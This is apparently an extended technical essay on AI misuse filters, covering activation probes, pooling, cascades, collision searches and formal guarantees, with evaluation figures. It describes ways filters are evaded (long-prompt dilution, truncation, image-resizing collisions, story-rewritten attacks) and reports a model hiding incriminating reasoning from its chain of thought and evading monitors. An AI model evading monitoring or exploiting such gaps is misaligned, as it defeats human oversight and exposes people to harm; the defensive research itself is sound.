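The same team trained linear probes on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming by testers whose work was not in the training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the classifier never flagged it while the model was writing.

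A probe that received the activations of every layer let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and every probe on fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe beat a text classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and nearly matched one built on Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

By the injectivity theorem, extra layers add no safety information in an idealised network, so their benefit must be in usable information.

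This seems to conflict with the *SingProbe Technical Report*, where reading more layers barely raised the AUROC. The results may differ because AUROC covers all thresholds, while Anthropic measured misses at a single strict threshold, on attacks by people trying to evade a filter.

Experiments on public models also support using several layers. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that computes the average activation of safe and unsafe prompts at each layer and measures how far a new prompt lies from each average. A learned weighting then combines the layers and drops those that add little. Across eight test sets, the method had an average F1 of 88.3 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 82.1 and 84.5 for two earlier methods that also use activations. The best separate guard model, WildGuard,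 scored 88.9. The earlier methods differ from the new one in more than the number of layers, so the gain can't be attributed to that difference alone.

A probe that reads every layer needs little computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

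Probes and text classifiers also tend to miss different attacks. When the team ranked the attacks by each classifier's score, the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier's ranking than the rankings of two text classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone, while combining two text classifiers helped only modestly.

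Combining two classifiers helps more when their errors are less correlated. Suppose two classifiers each separate harmful from harmless items by 3 standard deviations, with normally distributed scores. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, each catches 46% of harmful items. The average of their scores catches 50% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and 74% if the correlation is 0.3. Both of Anthropic's classifiers had access to the same exchange, so the improvement from combining them suggests that each had left some of its safety information unused.

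### Averages, attention and maxima

A probe that scores each token still has to turn many scores into one verdict. If token j has the score sⱼ and the text has n tokens, the usual choices are:

- Mean pooling: f = (1/n) Σ sⱼ
- Attention pooling: f = Σ wⱼsⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σ exp(aₖ), where the second sum runs over all tokens k
- Maximum pooling: f = max sⱼ

In attention pooling, aⱼ is a second learned score that sets how much token j counts. Kramár and colleagues also built the window probe from the first section, which applies attention pooling within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result.

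Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens that score 6 each, all other tokens score −2, and the filter flags any text whose total is above 0. Let aⱼ be 4 higher for those 20 tokens, so that each counts about 55 times as much as an ordinary token. The last column of the table shows a harmless text in which one token scores 6 but has an ordinary attention weight.

| Pooling | Harmful passage in a 40-token prompt | Same passage in a 10,000-token prompt | Harmless 10,000-token prompt with one stray token |
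|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 5.9 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Highest window of ten | 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.2 |

Attention pooling delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. With these numbers, it misses the passage once the prompt is longer than about 3,300 tokens. Maximum pooling never misses the passage, but it flags the harmless prompt because of a single token. Such false positives become more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, maximum pooling would flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens, but 59% of those with 900,000.

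The measured error rates follow the same pattern. Kramár and colleagues trained all but one of the probes in this table only on short prompts, while the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
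| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum in training and use | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest window of ten | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The second and third rows differ only in the pooling rule at the time of use. Changing that rule cut the share of long attacks missed from 88% to zero but raised the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts from zero to 44%.

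Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because activations for texts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the training hardware's memory. The test used only 436 of the team's 2,147 long attack prompts because the rest overlapped with the training data, so a difference of one percentage point is about four prompts.

The window probe helps mainly when text length changes between training and use. In the team's tests with Gemma 2 9B on public classification tasks without such a change, ordinary attention pooling had a median AUROC of 0.983 and the window probe had 0.979.

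Even with better pooling, the window probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. It also flagged 20% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the probe, so it may have missed fewer attacks partly because it flags more conversations in general.

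A filter that reads an answer as the model writes it has a related problem during training. It needs a score at every token, but the training label covers the whole exchange. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one of them later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at token t by

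wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵤ/τ),

where zₜ is the average of the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all positions u. Tokens that the probe already considers harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can stay confident about the opening. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy weight, which suits a filter that stops the answer at the first flag. The averaging and the weighting each reduced successful attacks, and the combination worked best. Windows much longer than 16 tokens made the probe worse.

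### Retraining the last layer

A probe uses the main model's activations as they are. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested an alternative, a classifier that shares most of the main model's layers but has its own copy of the last few. The developer trains only that copy, so the main model does not change.

The team used Claude 3 Sonnet and about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. They added to each prompt a question about whether the text was harmful, and trained the copied layers to complete the answer. For comparison, they trained separate text classifiers of several sizes on the same data. They scored the classifiers with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, because a filter with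 a higher false positive rate would be unusable.

The shared classifier with one retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size, and performed nearly as well as a retrained copy of the whole model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear gain over retraining one. The frozen layers had therefore kept nearly all the information about harm that full retraining could make usable, even though the model's developers had trained them for other purposes. Retraining the last layer may be enough because it contains an attention step, which lets the classifier gather evidence from every token in the prompt.

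On data like the training set, the partly retrained classifiers had much higher losses than full classifiers with the same test performance. The team attributes the partly retrained classifiers' good test results to their larger underlying model, which seems to generalize better to unfamiliar prompts. A developer who compared the classifiers only on familiar data would have picked the wrong one, as would also have happened in the autoencoder experiments of Smith and colleagues.

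The team also compared ways of pooling. A probe on the average activation did worse than even the smallest text classifier, which had 0.6% of the main model's computing cost. They then kept the trained probe and changed only how it combined tokens, using an exponential moving average:

EMAₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·EMAₜ₋₁.

The final score is the highest value this average reaches. This rule raised the probe's performance to between that of text classifiers using 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. The last two tokens make up three quarters of the average, so the rule behaves much like maximum pooling. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe with this rule missed 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

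Cunningham and colleagues gave only illustrative estimates of the computation the shared classifiers need, because the true figures depend on confidential details of the model. Their test attacks came from people who had targeted other models with other filters. An attacker who targeted a shared classifier might do better, since it is part of the model being attacked.

### Refusals and cost on real traffic

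Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to the cost of running the model. In December 2025, the system in the last row of the red-teaming table ran as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real traffic without blocking any of it. It would have refused 0.05% of that traffic.

Most of this sevenfold drop does not come from the choice of input. Cunningham and colleagues also measured the other three systems on production traffic:

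| System | Traffic refused | Computing cost, first row = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reimplemented two-classifier design already had a refusal rate far below the original's 0.38%, so a better implementation or different traffic must account for much of the drop. Reading the whole exchange roughly halved refusals again. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it but used far less compute.

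In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the larger text classifier. The final score for these exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the text classifier's, and the system refuses about one in 110 of them. The system judges the other 94.5% only by the probe's score, a single number computed from the activations, so no later stage can correct a miss.

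A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges. False alarms therefore cannot exceed 0.05% of traffic, but the rate does not measure how many refusals were correct or how much harmful traffic got through.

### What developers run in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several monitors with access to different information. In higher-risk uses, classifiers read the model's activations as it writes. If they detect a likely harmful answer, the system pauses it while a separate check examines the content, then blocks or resumes it. OpenAI trains new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models, which fits Duan's finding that frozen probes often fail after fine-tuning.

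A second system covers all conversations. Fast classifiers, some of them based on activations, decide only whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A larger reasoning model then judges whether the flagged content is dangerous. The classifiers discard almost everything except the topic, but this does limited damage because the reasoning model receives the conversation itself. However, a harmful request that hides its topic may never reach the reasoning model.

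Some harm can't be seen in any single conversation. OpenAI notes that a user can combine individually acceptable steps from different sessions, accounts and tools into an attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company has widened the context of its monitoring for higher-risk users to catch this. OpenAI also warns there that the added checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to security.

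Another monitor reads the conversation and the model's chain of thought and actions to detect actions that the user did not authorise. Some requests through OpenAI's API carry no identifier that links them, so the monitor can assess each request but cannot assemble the full sequence. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to. If the chain of thought omits the evidence, the monitor may still find it in the actions.

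During its own training and testing, OpenAI runs activation classifiers on every token the model produces and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of activity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Anthropic's 3.5% figure is not comparable because it is measured against an older filter.

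Anthropic releases some of its strongest models in two versions, one with safeguards for general use and one with fewer or none for approved users. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists real-time classifiers, controlled exemptions from them, and rewards for reporting ways around them. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic reports that it sent requests flagged by the cybersecurity classifiers to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user whose request is flagged by mistake then gets a weaker answer instead of none, which allows a lower threshold. The Natural 20 newsletter *mythos 5 just got released* reports Anthropic's figure that requests were rerouted in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, and these classifiers cover more subjects than the ones behind the 0.05% refusal rate, so the gap between the two figures reveals little about the classifiers'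 accuracy.

### Failures that nobody has found

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's probe-based system without finding a method that got it to answer all eight questions in enough detail. If testers found such methods at a constant rate of one per 580 hours, they would still find none in that time about 5% of the time. They did find one serious but less complete failure in 198,000 queries. At the failure rate of the old two-classifier system, that many queries would have produced 3.7 serious failures on average, but one or none about 12% of the time, so the lower count could also be due to chance.

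These calculations apply only to attackers like the testers. The system that combines a small exchange classifier with a larger one also had no complete failure in the reward programme, but expert testers outside the programme later broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues add that faults in the software around a classifier can let attackers bypass it, however good the classifier is.

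Ordinary traffic has no labels, so a harmful exchange that passes every check looks like any other. To test its misuse monitor, OpenAI combined borderline or risky cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had selected, and synthetic examples. Such a test measures how well the monitor handles known problems and can overstate its performance on attacks that no one has yet recognised.

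Outside researchers cannot check most of these results because the attacks, the traffic and the models' activations are private. They cannot train a second classifier on the same activations to find out whether a missed attack left a usable signal. Kramár and colleagues came closest to such a test when they changed the pooling rule and detected the attacks that had been missed.

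## How to measure the loss and design a filter around it

A developer with access to a filter's representation can train a second classifier on it to look for harm that the filter missed, a test that outside researchers usually cannot run. If the second classifier finds none, the information could still be present, so the developer needs a different kind of evidence to show that it is gone.

### Why success counts and failure does not

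A classifier's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) splits it into three parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y;Z) + KL.

KL is the average divergence between the true probability of harm given Z and the probability that the classifier reports. It is never negative, so dropping it gives the bound that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) derive in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*:

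I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

If half of the test items are harmful, H(Y) is 1 bit. A classifier with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits then proves that the representation holds at least 0.7 bits of safety information. A classifier with a cross-entropy of 1.2 bits gives a bound of −0.2 bits, which is useless because mutual information is never negative. The high cross-entropy could come from a representation with little information or from a bad classifier with a large KL divergence. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the information is zero only if no decoder beats a guess based on the label's frequency.

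Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe, even a complex one, because it gives the tightest bound. The probabilities also need to be calibrated. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time but always reports 99.99% confidence. Its cross-entropy is 0.66 bits, which gives a lower bound of only 0.34 bits of information. If the developer uses separate data to rescale its confidence to 95%, the bound rises to 0.71 bits, even though the verdicts are the same. The test items must also be new to the classifier.

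CLIP learns to match images with captions, but it often confuses correct captions with ones that attach a colour to the wrong object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that CLIP's image embeddings nevertheless record which colour belongs to which object, well enough to pick out a red sphere among objects that are red or spherical but not both. The matching step had failed to use this information, so a model's failure on a task does not prove that its embeddings lack the information needed.

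A successful probe result applies only to the label as the test data define it. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) report that a linear probe on activations from before the model writes its first token detects harmful intent with an AUROC above 0.9. But *False Sense of Security* (2025) rewrote malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping their structure, and the models' activations for the two versions still clustered together. If the harmful items in a test share a structure that the harmless ones lack, the bound may apply to information about that structure rather than about harm.

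### Searching for collisions

To prove that a representation has lost information, the developer needs a collision, meaning two inputs with different labels and the same representation. No classifier applied to that representation can tell the two inputs apart. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) proves this for deterministic classifiers.

Exact collisions are most likely in the steps before the network. The easiest ones to build come from truncation. If a filter reads only the first 256 tokens, a tester can add a harmful request to the end of a longer harmless document.

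Resizing images can also cause collisions. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) studies the software that shrinks pictures before a vision-language model receives them. Each output pixel is a weighted sum of nearby input pixels, and the weights are integers, so some patterns cancel exactly. With one common method that halves the size of an image, adding a multiple of the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) to four neighbouring columns leaves the result unchanged. The team used such patterns to draw marks that people can see in the original but that vanish in the smaller version. In one pair, the first image showed three marks and the second showed two, but the model received identical data, which the team confirmed by comparing cryptographic fingerprints. The model's outputs for the two images were identical in all 18 pairs the team scored.

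If a share κ of test pairs collide, no classifier can have a balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rate and the share of harmless items it allows) above 1 − κ/2. If 10% collide, the limit is 95%. The team could build collisions for 17 of the 20 configurations it examined. It used questions about reasoning and counting, not harmful content, and did not measure how often natural images collide. However, an attacker can choose an image size for which collisions can be built.

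If the developer finds no exact collisions, they can look for pairs that are close together, for example by finding each harmful item's nearest harmless neighbour in an existing collection. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) measures closeness by an item's highest cosine similarity to any other item, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Near-duplicates become more common as a collection grows, so a search of a small sample will miss many close pairs.

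Another method compares the encoder with a reference encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) kept image pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs. People answered 95.7% correctly, while most of the vision-language models scored below random guessing. The method misses blind spots that both encoders share. *MediConfusion* (2024) collected medical images that had similar representations in one encoder and found that their representations were also very similar in two others.

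Testers can also write the pairs themselves. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists small edits that change the meaning of a sentence:

- attaching a description to a different noun
- swapping who does what to whom, as in "can my neighbour poison me" and "can I poison my neighbour"
- adding or moving a negation

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, used edits of this sort to audit a deployed check on AI agents. The check embeds an instruction and its rewritten version, and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 edits that changed the meaning. One edit turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", but the similarity was still 0.96.

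Pairs of reversed and paraphrased instructions need controls for word overlap, because a reversed instruction usually keeps most of the original's words and a faithful paraphrase replaces them. When Frias compared the two without this control, every reversal had a higher cosine similarity to the original than every paraphrase in 13 of 18 comparisons. With word overlap balanced, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across encoders, and the best two distinguished reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The better embeddings therefore contained information about the reversal, but the fixed threshold could not use it. Each combination of meaning and overlap had only ten pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

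Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that if two representations differ at all, some classifier can tell them apart, so no similarity threshold can prove that information was lost. A near-collision only suggests a loss. To check, the developer can train a new classifier on half of the close pairs and test it on the other half. If the new classifier succeeds, the old one was at fault. If strong classifiers keep failing, the information is unusable for practical purposes, even if it is still there.

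### Comparing the representation with the full input

A search for collisions finds examples but doesn't measure how much harm a filter misses because of its representation. To estimate that, the developer trains two strong classifiers on the same labelled examples, one using the raw input and the other using the representation. The developer then tests both on the same new items, from sources not used in training. Each classifier's threshold is set on separate harmless items from the new sources so that both have the same false positive rate, and the developer compares the share of harmful items each one catches.

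If the classifier on the raw input does clearly better, the input contains a signal that the other classifier did not use. The next step is to train stronger classifiers on the representation and search for collisions among the items they still miss. If the classifier on the representation does better, the one on the raw input is too weak or has too little data, since the representation cannot hold more safety information than the input. If they do equally well, both may still miss the same items.

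*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) shows how much the choice of test data matters. Schwarz trained probes on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on pairs of requests about the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. On 70 such pairs, the probes' AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

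Most of this was not lost information. New classifiers trained on matched pairs, using activations at a different layer and token, reached AUROCs between 0.980 and 0.995 on held-out pairs. A classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.955, so the pairs still differed in wording, which may explain part of the activation classifiers' success. Tests of sensitivity to intent should include a word-frequency classifier as a control.

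New data should also come from a different writer. Frias tried to repair the failed check by giving a classifier both the cosine similarity and the word overlap. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 75% on the data used to fit it but 53% on pairs from a separate authoring session.

The comparison also shows where to intervene. If the gap comes from missing context, the remedy is an exchange classifier, and if it comes from pooling, the remedy is a different pooling rule. If it comes from the encoder, the remedy may be to add a safety readout during the encoder's training. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every model update, and the comparison needs repeating then too.

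### How many test cases

If a filter catches all of n independent harmful cases, its true miss rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. The miss rate could still be as high as about 1% after no misses in 300 cases, or about 2.6% after three. Published intervals are often two-sided, which raises the upper limit slightly, so Schwarz reports that no false alarms in 250 harmless prompts still allows a false alarm rate of 1.5%.

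The rule assumes independent cases. Three hundred variations on ten jailbreak templates are much closer to ten cases than to 300.

Measuring false positive rates takes far larger samples because the targets are lower. To show that a filter flags at most 0.1% of harmless traffic, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms. A filter that flags 0.1% would pass that test only 5% of the time. With 100,000 items, the tester would expect about 100 false alarms from such a filter and could estimate its rate to within about 20%.

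Comparing two classifiers takes fewer items if both judge the same ones, since only the items they disagree on matter. Suppose the classifier on the raw input catches 12 harmful items that the classifier on the representation misses, and the reverse happens 3 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

### A hypothetical cascade

A cascade lets a filter use a lossy representation for most traffic and the full text for the rest. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. A low-compute screen on the representation passes 10% of the traffic, including 98 of the harmful exchanges, to a larger classifier. That classifier uses the full text, catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones.

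| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 |
| The screen passes on | 98 | 99,902 |
| The larger classifier blocks | 93 | 400 |
| Users receive | 7 | 999,500 |

The screen clears two harmful exchanges, which never reach the larger classifier. A perfect second stage could catch only the other 98, so improving it would catch at most five more than it does now. About one in five blocked exchanges is harmful.

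Running the larger classifier on everything would catch 95 harmful exchanges instead of 93, but at the same error rates it would wrongly block 4,000 harmless ones and need ten times as much computation. Its error rates may be different on the exchanges that the screen passes on. The harmless ones among them look more suspicious than average, so the larger classifier may block more than 0.4% of them. The developer has to measure both error rates on those exchanges.

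Spot checks of the cleared traffic would rarely find the screen's misses. If reviewers read 9,000 of the 900,000 cleared exchanges, they would have only a 2% chance of seeing either of the two harmful ones. A better test sends known attacks through the screen, but it needs many of them. If the screen flags 98 of 100 test attacks, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 93% to 99.8%.

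As with encoder 1, the second stage helps with collisions only if it reads the original input. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested two automatic scores for deciding whether a model should do more computation on an image. With both scores, all 80 of the test's colliding pairs went on to further reasoning, which could not help.

*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a cascade of this kind for AI agents. A small network maps each query's embedding to a point, and the system compares the point's distances from a "harmful" centre and a "harmless" one. Clearly harmless queries pass through, and a language model judges the doubtful ones using stored safety rules. With GPT-4o as the agent, the system refused more than 93% of harmful requests and scored up to 63.6% on harmless tasks.

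### Joining two representations

Another way to recover lost information is to give the classifier two different representations of the same input, Z₁ and Z₂. By the chain rule, Z₂ adds I(Y;Z₂|Z₁) to the information that Z₁ carries about the safety label Y. This term is never negative, so adding Z₂ cannot lower the limit on the classifier's performance. The classifier can always ignore Z₂. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a classifier that ignores an added representation to show that two models can make identical predictions from very different representations.

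Adding Z₂ helps only if it separates harmful from harmless inputs that Z₁ merges. In the four-request example, encoder 1 merges the harmful request A with B, and C with D. Suppose a second encoder merges A with C, and B with D. A filter using either encoder alone has an error of at least 25%, but together the encoders identify every request, and the error falls to zero. An encoder that also merges A with B but separates C from D would add information about the requests and nothing about which are harmful. A developer can therefore check whether a candidate encoder separates the collisions already found for the first.

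The guarantee applies only to the best possible classifier, so a trained one may do worse with more inputs if it has few labelled examples. It also requires the classifier to receive both representations separately, because summing them can merge inputs that the two representations distinguish. *Eyes Wide Shut?* first combined CLIP and DINOv2 by taking a weighted sum of their features. A larger share of DINOv2 made the model better at visual details but worse at following instructions. When the researchers instead interleaved the two sets of features, so that the model received both, it got better at visual details without getting worse at following instructions.

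### What formal guarantees certify

Red-teaming can only find attacks that somebody tries, so some researchers want mathematical proof that a guardrail works. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) offers such proofs for the last step of a classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the final activations, adds a constant b and converts the result into a probability.

They collect the representations of 10,000 known toxic texts and draw a box around them, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each coordinate i. The lowest sum anywhere in the box is

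z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

where wᵢ are the classifier's weights. If even this point scores above the threshold, the classifier provably flags every point in the box.

The team trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and every box failed for all three. A box fails if any point in it scores below the threshold, even if no text produces that point. But the classifiers also made real errors here, because some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored below the threshold.

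The team then fitted normal distributions to the toxic representations and calculated how much of their probability lay above the threshold, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. On test data, however, GPT-2 had the lowest AUROC, at 0.82 against 0.96 for BERT and 0.99 for Llama. With a much lower threshold, BERT's coverage rose to 100%, but its precision at that threshold implies that it flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts. The certificate covers only harmful texts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%.

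None of this applies to inputs that the encoder has merged, because the proof starts from the representation. When a harmful and a harmless text share a point, the classifier is guaranteed to block both if the point is inside a certified box, and may allow both if it is outside every box. The box depends on known examples, and for Llama a single box contained only 23% of new toxic texts. Kezins and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee about the encoder.

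*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) starts closer to the text, with a detector that processes the embeddings of individual tokens in sequence and so avoids the loss from averaging them. The paper reports that this detector can be certified, while a probe on the average cannot. However, a proof about a detector's scores does not establish that the texts it groups together deserve the same label.

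### The costs of reading more

Giving a filter more of the input raises the best performance it can reach but also makes it slower and more expensive. Artificial Analysis notes that a system can often check a prompt while the main model starts work, but may have to hold back text from an answer until the check finishes. According to Kumar and colleagues, guards that use a language model to reason about content are typically 5 to 10 times slower than ordinary classifiers. In a cascade, the average cost per exchange is the cost of the screen plus the cost of the larger classifier times the share of exchanges passed to it. If the larger classifier costs 100 times as much as the screen and receives 10% of the traffic, the cascade costs 11% as much as running the larger classifier on everything.

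Passing on more traffic also causes more false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold makes the hypothetical screen pass on 20% of exchanges and 99 of the 100 harmful ones. The cascade then catches about one more harmful exchange, wrongly blocks 400 more harmless ones and runs the larger classifier twice as often. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if one missed harm is worse than about 420 wrongful blocks plus the extra computation. That is probably true of instructions that help someone build a biological weapon, but probably not of insults on a social platform.

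Full text is also more sensitive to store and share than embeddings, but the difference is smaller than it seems. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) reconstructed close paraphrases of short texts from commercial embeddings. The method recovered a question about best practices for managing a remote team almost word for word from one embedding. For a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes, it returned one about symptoms and treatment. Anyone who obtains an embedding may therefore be able to learn about a person's medical concern, so a company that keeps only embeddings still has to protect them as it would the messages.
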